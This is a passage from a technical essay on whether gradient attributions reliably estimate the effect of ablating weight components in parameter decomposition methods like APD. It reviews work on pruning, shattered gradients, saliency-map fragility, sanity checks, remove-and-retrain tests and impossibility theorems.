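- With two layers of neurons, a signal can pass through either layer alone or through both. A route through one layer involves two matrices, and a route through both involves four. The factor can lie anywhere between 2 and 4, depending on how the network has spread a function over the layers, so functions of equal importance can have different attributions.

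The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong in the deepest of these networks. APD did become harder to use with more layers, which is consistent with this, but other things also change with depth, and no experiment has isolated the effect of ranking errors.

A simple correction is to divide the gradient by the number of variables wherever a network multiplies variables together. Edin and colleagues adopt this rule from earlier work and use it for products of activations, such as attention weights and values. Applied to the weights 2 and 3, it would halve both attributions, from 6 to 3. The component containing both would then have the correct attribution of 6, but each weight's own attribution would be half its true effect. The true effect is 6 for either weight alone and for both together, so no method that adds up one fixed number per weight can be right in all three cases.

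### Vanishing at the optimum

All these examples estimate a change in the output itself. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, so the effect of an ablation can instead be summarised by a single number, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new output probabilities. A divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so it is at its minimum at the unablated weights. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so the first-order estimate is zero for every component on every input.

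Suppose an ablation lowers an output from 6 to 2, and we measure divergence as the squared difference. The true divergence is 4² = 16. If the output is linear in the component and we remove only a fraction s of it, the divergence is (4s)² = 16s². Its slope is 32s, which is zero at s = 0, so the first-order estimate is zero.

APD avoids this by computing a separate estimate for each output before squaring. It then averages the squares and takes the square root. The average is the leading nonzero term in the expansion of the mean squared difference between the outputs, so APD gets a second-order estimate of the divergence from first derivatives alone. This requires one backward pass per output, which is practical in a toy network but not in a language model. Braun and colleagues think that random sampling techniques might one day reduce this to a single pass.

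A milder form of the problem appeared in some of the earliest work on the subject, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* (1988), which aimed to remove the least relevant units from small networks. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it instead. They multiplied each unit's activity by a coefficient α, equal to 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent, and used the negative derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1 as the estimate. APD later applied the same first-order approximation to parameter components.

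They trained their networks on the squared error, but found that it gave poor estimates of relevance when the outputs were close to their targets. The derivative of (t − o)², where t is the target and o the output, contains the factor t − o, so examples that the network has learned well contribute almost nothing to the estimate. In one test, a network had to learn a rule with a single exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which by the paper's count covered 15 of the 16 cases, and another handled the exception. Estimates based on the squared error were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, wrongly ranking the exception unit as more relevant. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and dominated the estimates.

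Mozer and Smolensky therefore computed relevance from the absolute error, |t − o|, whose slope does not shrink as the output approaches the target. Average relevance over 100 runs was then 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception. They still trained with the squared error, so computing relevance required a separate backward pass. The same change would not work for a loss that measures divergence from a model's own output, because the difference is exactly zero at the start and the absolute value has no derivative at zero.

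They also found that the derivatives fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average. At each step, the new estimate was 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest derivative, which means a derivative from five steps earlier still had about a third of the weight of the newest. This helps when the network is changing. But in APD the target network is fixed, and averaging over inputs would erase the differences that APD needs to make its selections.

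Even with these repairs, the estimates could be far too small. In a task with four inputs, only one of which the network needed, that input had a true relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46. The estimate still ranked it far ahead of the other three. In another task, the researchers reduced seven input features to two, removing the least relevant one at a time and retraining after each removal. The remaining pair was sufficient in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have left a sufficient pair in 9.5%. The estimates can therefore rank parts correctly despite large errors in size, at least when one part matters much more than the rest and retraining follows each removal.

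Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, responded to the vanishing gradient by discarding the first-order term altogether. They deleted single weights from a trained network that read handwritten digits. Once training has converged, the error is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, and the first term that remains is the curvature. They estimated the rise in error from deleting a weight u_k as

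s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²,

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. They could compute all of these for about the cost of a gradient. For several weights at once they added up the separate values, ignoring the entries of H that link one weight to another. Those entries were the expensive ones: the full table for their network of about 2,600 weights has some 6.5 million entries.

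The sum of the s_k values predicted the actual error well until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the total. Beyond that, the prediction was too low, which they attributed to the ignored interactions between weights and to higher-order terms for the larger weights. The interactions can matter even with two weights. If the error is (u₁ + u₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1, each has an s_k of 1, so the predicted rise from deleting both is 2, but the true rise is 4. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

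For parameter components, the interactions between weights often matter most. In the network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3, the output is linear in each weight separately, so both diagonal entries of H are zero and a diagonal correction leaves the estimate at 12. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, and including them subtracts ½ × 12 = 6, which gives the correct answer. One gradient serves every component, but this curvature term needs a separate calculation through the network for each component on each input. Ablating that component on that input gives the exact effect with only one forward pass.

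## How much do gradients change from one input to the next?

The errors in the last section arise on a single input. APD ranks attributions from thousands of inputs together, so it also matters how they vary between inputs. Researchers use the word noise for several kinds of variation:

- Local fluctuation: the gradient changes sharply between two inputs that the network handles in almost the same way.
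- Context dependence: a component matters on some inputs and not on others.
- Sampling variance: the result for a finite batch depends on which inputs happen to be in it.

Smoothing away all variation in gradients between inputs would remove the errors due to local fluctuation and sampling variance, but it would also remove context dependence, which a decomposition method is meant to detect.

The last section's ReLU with a fixed offset of −10 is an example of local fluctuation. An input of 10.01 has an attribution of 10.01 and an input of 9.99 has an attribution of 0, but removing them changes the output by only 0.01 and 0. Ablation can therefore distinguish local fluctuation from context dependence. If the attributions differ between two inputs but the ablation effects don't, the difference in attribution is an error.

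### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, a small change in the input can switch many neurons on or off at once. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues measured how gradients change between nearby inputs in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They used networks with random weights, one number as input, one as output, and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, even though neighbouring inputs were only 0.016 apart.

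Their explanation counts paths. In a ReLU network, the derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path passes through one neuron per layer, contributes the product of the weights along it, and counts only if all its neurons are active. Suppose that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons in common, as if coin tosses decided which neurons are active. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. The remaining paths have independent random weights and add nothing to the correlation, which leaves

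correlation between the two gradients = 1/2^L.

This is 0.06 after 4 layers and 0.001 after 10.

Skip connections slow the decline because a path that bypasses a layer is active for every input. The correlation after L layers is then (3/4)^L, or 0.06 for 10 layers. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, the correlation falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. For 100 such layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1.

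The shattering result concerns derivatives with respect to neurons and inputs, but it extends to weights, because the derivative with respect to a weight is the derivative with respect to the neuron it feeds, multiplied by the incoming activation. Shattering also makes average gradients less useful. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the average gradient over a batch shrank with depth relative to the spread of the gradients, much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

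Shattering probably did little to make APD fragile. Balduzzi and colleagues analyze networks with random weights and expect shattering to decrease during training. APD takes its attributions from a trained network, and its toy networks had at most two layers of ReLUs. The formula also describes unrelated inputs, whose gradients may differ for good reasons. Early in APD's training, the gradients that update its components come from a nearly random network, but every method that starts with random components has this problem, whether or not it uses attributions.

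### Averaging over nearby inputs

Most of the early evidence on local fluctuation comes from saliency maps, which show how strongly an image classifier's score for a class responds to each pixel. Maps made from plain gradients look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the speckles were local fluctuation. They moved from one image to a copy so similar that people could not tell the two apart, and found that the derivative for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image several times and average the maps:

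M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ),

where M(x) is the map for image x and each εᵢ is a fresh sample of noise. A noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 samples brought little further improvement. The evidence is weak by current standards. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody knew what the correct map was, and they offered their explanation as a conjecture.

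Averaging works when the slope fluctuates around a steady trend. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Changing the input from 1 to 0 changes the output by about 1, while gradient-times-input can give almost any value from −9 to 11 for inputs near 1. Averaging the slope over a few ripples, each about 0.006 wide, gives the right answer.

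Averaging the slope over nearby inputs doesn't work when the slope is misleading throughout the neighbourhood. In the ReLU example, averaging would give a stable attribution of about 5 on both inputs, but the true effects are still 0.01 and 0. Averaging also doesn't fix saturation, because the nearby slopes are close to zero too.

SmoothGrad would have another problem on APD's toy networks, where most inputs are exactly zero. Adding noise to every input would activate features that should be absent, and the average would mix their gradients with those of the features actually present. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes a similar problem in images, where the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range and creates new noise in the attribution map. Adding noise to the weights instead would avoid activating absent features. NoiseGrad, which *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural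 Networks* (2024) lists as a relative of SmoothGrad, does this, but it still produces attributions for inputs, not weights.

### How fragile are saliency maps?

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how attribution maps change when 512 correctly classified photographs are altered slightly. They moved each pixel randomly up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 256, which left the predicted label unchanged. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. Images of this kind have about 50,000 pixels, so two random selections of 1,000 would share about 2%. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it more, though integrated gradients were affected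 least.

Random changes rearranged the important pixels locally but left the overall shape of the maps much the same. This is mildly encouraging for parameter components, since a component's attribution sums many entries of the gradient, and some of the fluctuations may cancel.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly describes the gradient at its own image, so the fragility is in the network. They did not test whether removing the same pixels would have different effects on the two images, so their result shows that gradients change quickly but not how much of the change is error.

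They explain the fragility with a single neuron that computes g(w · x), where g is some curved function. Its gradient is g′(w · x) times w, and a small change δ in the input changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion:

relative change = (w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

If w has length 1 and each input moves randomly by ±ε, then w · δ is typically about ε, however many inputs there are. If every change matches the sign of its weight, w · δ can reach ε√d for d inputs, or 100ε for 10,000 inputs. This is why designed changes are so effective in high dimensions. A single neuron scales all the pixels equally, so their ranking changes only if several neurons respond differently. APD is more exposed, because even a change of scale on one example can alter its selections across the batch.

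Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made one image's map look like another's. For example, they adjusted a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat. The adjustments were barely visible, and the classifier's output hardly changed. They did this for six attribution methods, with 100 images for each.

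They trace the problem to curvature. Consider all the images that give the same output as the original. These form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as we move along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. In a ReLU network it consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient jumps at every crease. Replacing each ReLU with softplus,

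softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)),

rounds off the creases, and a smaller β rounds them more. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the direction of the gradient can then change by at most β × C × (distance along the surface), where C depends on the weights.

For a single neuron, they also prove that using softplus is equivalent to averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy inputs. Softplus takes one pass instead of the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs. In deeper networks, the maps from the two methods only looked similar, but both methods largely undid the manipulation when applied to the altered images. In the earlier ReLU example, softplus with β = 1 would give attributions of 5.03 and 4.97 instead of 10.01 and 0. It therefore has the same weakness as SmoothGrad, because its estimates are close to each other but don't match the ablations.

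### From pixels to weights

The same mathematics applies fairly well to weight gradients. When a neuron switches on or off, the gradient with respect to its incoming weights changes as abruptly as the gradient with respect to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues repeat their single-neuron calculation for weight gradients and get the same relative change, though they leave out a small term for the change in the input itself.

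Ghorbani and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing component attributions. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Each estimate is the dot product of a fixed vector for that training example with the gradient of the test image's loss with respect to the weights. A component's attribution has the same form, except that the component is the fixed vector and an output replaces the loss. They trained the last layer of an image classifier to tell roses from sunflowers, and ranked its 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 200 test images. Random changes to the test images of about 10 brightness levels only reduced the rank correlation to 0.8 on average. When they designed the changes to alter the ranking, 8 levels were enough to leave only two of the five most influential images in the top five.

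APD's inputs aren't designed to attack it, so the milder result is the relevant one. But the experiment used only the last layer's weights, which have no ReLU after them, so it doesn't test components that lie in earlier layers or span several layers. None of the image studies measured how component attributions change between similar inputs, or compared such changes with ablations.

### How stable are circuits found by attribution?

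More recent evidence comes from language models. A circuit is a small set of connections, or edges, that accounts for one behaviour of a model. To find one, researchers often score every edge by attribution patching, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the results vary.

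Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. These measurements have no estimation error, so this variation is context dependence. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that the gradient adds noise of its own. However, the standard deviation was generally smaller for the estimates than for the exact effects, and the mean had shrunk by a larger proportion. Independent noise added to the true effects would have made the standard deviation larger. A gradient that misses much of the effect on some inputs would fit the results better.

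They then searched for circuits again on data altered in three ways. The first was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. For the other two, they generated new datasets and rephrased the prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1. The table gives the average overlap for every case in which they ran all three tests. The tasks are to complete a sentence with the right person's name and to continue a year range with a later year.

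| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are more sensitive to sampling than to wording, but the comparison may not be fair. A bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on names, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some other difference between the runs, such as the size of the datasets, may explain part of the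 gap.

Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. On the task with years, one choice of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave a circuit of 28, and the two shared only 3 edges. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs. Some edges did recur across settings. When many settings were varied at once to produce 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at least once and 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

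It is unclear how much of this instability the gradient caused, because Méloux and colleagues did not build circuits from exact effects for comparison. They argue that averaging over a finite dataset and then applying a cutoff would magnify small differences in any scores. Circuit discovery also looks for one set of edges for all inputs, so context dependence makes its averages less certain. APD avoids this difficulty by making separate selections for each input.

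### How noise flips a selection

APD does share the cutoff, so a small attribution error can change which component it trains. Suppose that on a certain kind of input, ablating component A changes the output by 0.50 and ablating B changes it by 0.48, and that APD has one selection left for each such input. With exact attributions, it always selects A. If each attribution is instead 0.05 too high or too low, independently and with equal probability, APD selects B whenever A's is too low and B's is too high, which happens a quarter of the time. The table shows the result for a batch with 400 such inputs.

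| Error in the attributions | A's attribution | B's attribution | Inputs on which APD trains A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 400 |
| Random | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.43 or 0.53 | about 300 |
| Random, with A also 0.10 too low | 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.43 or 0.53 | about 100 |

If the random errors on different inputs are independent, the count of 300 varies by only about 9 from one batch to the next. Batch averaging therefore removes nearly all the fluctuation, but B still receives a quarter of the updates. The errors average to zero in the attributions but still bias the selections, because A should be selected every time and errors can only lower its count. This may do little harm, since A gets three times as many updates as B, so its attribution should grow faster and the flips should become rarer.

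When the gradient consistently underestimates A, averaging makes the problem worse, because B is selected on about 300 of the 400 inputs in every batch. Local fluctuation is therefore less dangerous to APD than the recurring errors described in the last section, as long as the batch contains enough inputs of the same kind. In the network with 100 functions, each function is active on about 20 of the 2,048 inputs in a batch. If a kind of input appeared only 4 times in a batch, random errors alone would give B at least half the selections in about a quarter of the batches. Later batches could correct this, unless B's early updates had already raised its attribution above A's.

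The position of the cutoff also matters. With 40 features, an average input needs two components, but Braun and colleagues allowed one selection per input, so the cutoff falls among components that the inputs need. If a feature's attribution grows with its value, a flip there mostly means that a component is trained on a different input instead of one where its feature is weak, but it still learns the feature.

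In the network with 100 functions, APD selects more components than the inputs need, so the cutoff falls among components they don't need. These components probably have small, similar attributions, and tiny errors can change which of them APD trains.

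## What do the sanity checks for saliency maps show?

An attribution can be stable and still contain no information about the network. An edge detector marks the sharp transitions in an image without using a network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps of the same image. Nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary image classifier, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker requirement, that the map should change when the network loses what it has learned.

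Plain gradients passed this study's tests, and the methods that clearly failed alter the gradient in a way that APD does not. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless cite the study in the SPD paper as evidence against gradient attributions for weight components.

### Randomising weights and labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output layer to the input, and compared the map with the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

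For photographs, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). It compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, using both signed and absolute values. For photographs it added two measures of visual similarity: the structural similarity index, which compares images patch by patch, and a correlation between edge directions.

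Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. GradCAM uses the gradient only to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
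| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights plausible parts of the image | Fail |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, also failed. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

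For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the result depends on the measure. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when it was computed on signed values, but stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. In the absolute-value maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues also found this resemblance with two measures of visual similarity, even though they kept the signs when computing them.

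### Where the leftover similarity comes from

Both of these methods multiply a gradient by the input, and randomising the weights changes only the gradient. So if black is encoded as zero, a black pixel's score is zero in every network.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, measured how much this matters in *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. Two lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in half their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. When they counted only the other pixels, the correlation between the absolute values of the attributions dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the same images by random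 vectors gives 0.42, so the shared brightness of the pixels explains the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero.

They looked only at integrated gradients on MNIST, and they did not argue that the maps are trustworthy. But their arithmetic explains the high rank correlations well, and the later version of the study also reports that the signs change.

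The architecture also leaves traces of the image in the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region but differs at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient even if the filter is random.

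### Is a map that changes more a better map?

Adebayo and colleagues treated similar maps from trained and random networks as a sign that a method ignores the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the maps may be similar because both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too.

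They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the change. In a harder task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time. In the examples shown, both it and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, and the maps from random networks looked different. The researchers compared the maps by eye, but here they knew which object the map should highlight. The result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not that it is accurate on ordinary photographs.

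Noisy maps also score well on the test. To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random ones, and all four average similarities were within 0.002 of zero. A method that drew new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for structural similarity and argues that the test favours plain gradients, whose fluctuations in deep networks resemble noise.

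Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top, because it leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations through random weights, and one group is ten times as strong, the weak group's total contribution exceeds the strong group's only about 3% of the time when the strong group's is positive. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar.

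Their experiment most relevant to decomposition compares the sanity check with occlusion, which is ablation applied to inputs. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches one by one with blurred copies and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. The sanity check was therefore a poor guide to which method best predicts the effect of removing part of an image.

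This comparison is a little unfair to gradient-times-input, which estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero rather than blurring it. Estimating the effect of blurring would require multiplying the gradient by the difference between the original and blurred pixels. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occluded images are partly implausible and that a different kind of occlusion would give different measurements. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that do.

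Hedström's team tried to fix the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a map no longer scores well just because it is noisy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad then scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, instead of comparing maps directly, on the assumption that a random network should give a less orderly map.

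All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all ten passed when the test was treated as pass or fail. But in the rankings, guided backpropagation now came above plain gradients, no method was best on every task, and in some settings random attributions ranked slightly above GradCAM or SmoothGrad. They also scored the tests themselves for consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, but its best score was only 0.74.

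*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original procedure. It randomises a network from the top and compares absolute rank correlations, the measure that gave integrated gradients its misleadingly high similarity.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Occlusion can lower a network's accuracy by making images look unfamiliar, as well as by removing information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than the loss of information.

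Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They applied the test to 18 attribution variants on three photograph datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

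This result counts against gradients more than anything in the randomisation tests. However, ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels gave a new network, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them. If two pixels contain the same information and the original network used only one, removing that pixel would ruin its prediction, but the new network could learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed.

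Remove-and-retrain tests also consistently favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). A plausible reason is that the top pixels in a speckled map are scattered, so a new network can fill them in from their neighbours after they are removed, while those in a blurry map cover whole regions. Results on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fit this explanation. Removing the top 70% of pixels according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy, whereas smoother maps scored much better. Smoothing one of the paper's own finer maps raised its score to match the smoothest methods. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

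Retraining would be even less suitable for judging a decomposition. If we removed a component and retrained the network, it could relearn the missing function from the data. We would find out whether the task needs that function, but not whether the original network used the component to perform it.

### Shifting the inputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether saliency maps stay the same when the numbers that represent an image change but the network's output doesn't. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel of the MNIST images, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. They then compared the original network with a second one that had the same weights but different first-layer biases, adjusted so that both networks gave the same output for every image. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical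 maps for the two networks, but gradient-times-input produced different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps if the baseline was a black image in each encoding, and different maps if it was all zeros in both. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of subtracting 1, integrated gradients gave different maps even with the black baseline.

A single neuron is enough to show why. Suppose its output is 2x and x = 1, so the output is 2. After the shift, x is 0 and the bias is 2, so the output is still 2. Gradient-times-input is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. Both attributions are exactly right, because setting x to zero lowers the first output from 2 to 0 and leaves the second at 2. They differ because an input of 0 in the second network corresponds to an input of 1 in the first. An occlusion test with zero as its baseline would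 differ between the two networks in the same way.

Component attributions have the same dependence. If the component is the weight 2, its attribution is also 2 before the shift and 0 after it, because the bias now supplies the whole output. The effect of ablating the weight changes in the same way, so switching from gradients to ablations would not help. APD leaves biases out of its components, so how a researcher encodes the inputs can affect which components seem important.

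Another change to the network does leave component attributions unchanged. In a ReLU network, we can double the weights leading into a neuron, including its bias, and halve the weights leading out without changing the output. The gradient for each incoming weight then halves while the weight doubles, so their product stays the same, whereas an attribution based on the gradient alone would change.

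### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Since plain gradients describe only the slope at one point, many researchers prefer methods that compare the input with a baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can make matters worse. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
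- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from game theory. Plain gradients lack the first property.

The theorem concerns inferring how a model behaves when one feature varies within a small interval around its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls. It assumes that the feature can take values outside the interval and that the baseline puts some weight there. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with suitable piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random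 guessing.

An example with one feature shows the mechanism. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs 2x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 2 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 2 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires both attributions to be 2. But near x = 1, raising x increases model A's output and decreases model B's, a difference reflected in their gradients of 2 and −2.

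In the same example, integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of ablation. Setting x to 0 lowers both outputs by 2, and integrated gradients gives 2 for both models. Gradient-times-input gives 2 and −2, so it has the wrong sign for model B. The theorem concerns small changes near the present value, so it doesn't rule out using complete methods to estimate the effect of full removal. It is also a worst-case result over a class of models, although Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average too, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend running the model repeatedly with the relevant changes instead, which for components means ablation.

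The theorem does not apply to APD's attributions because they are not complete. In a network with several layers, they count the same effect more than once. Replacing the gradient with integrated gradients, on a path from zero weights to the trained ones, would make the attributions complete, but they still would not match ablations. In the network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3, integrated gradients would assign each weight half the effect of ablating it.

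Two related theorems concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A parameter component is already a group of weights with one score, but it may not be the right group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal version in the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models in which the features rank differently. APD decomposes one fixed network, so this conflict would arise only if we wanted the same ranking for several networks trained on the same task.

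### What carries over to weight components?

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the methods that clearly failed the randomisation test, change the rules of the backward pass, whereas APD uses the ordinary gradient. APD's formula is closest to gradient-times-input, with the component in place of the image, so the mixed result for gradient-times-input is the relevant one. APD also squares its estimates, which removes their signs. When signs were removed in the test, the maps from trained and random networks kept a high rank correlation.

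Component attributions might look insensitive to the weights for the same reason. If we kept the components fixed and replaced the network's gradient with a random vector, a longer component would tend to have a larger dot product with it. For example, if one of two perpendicular components were twice as long as the other, it would get the larger attribution about 70% of the time, whatever the network had learned.

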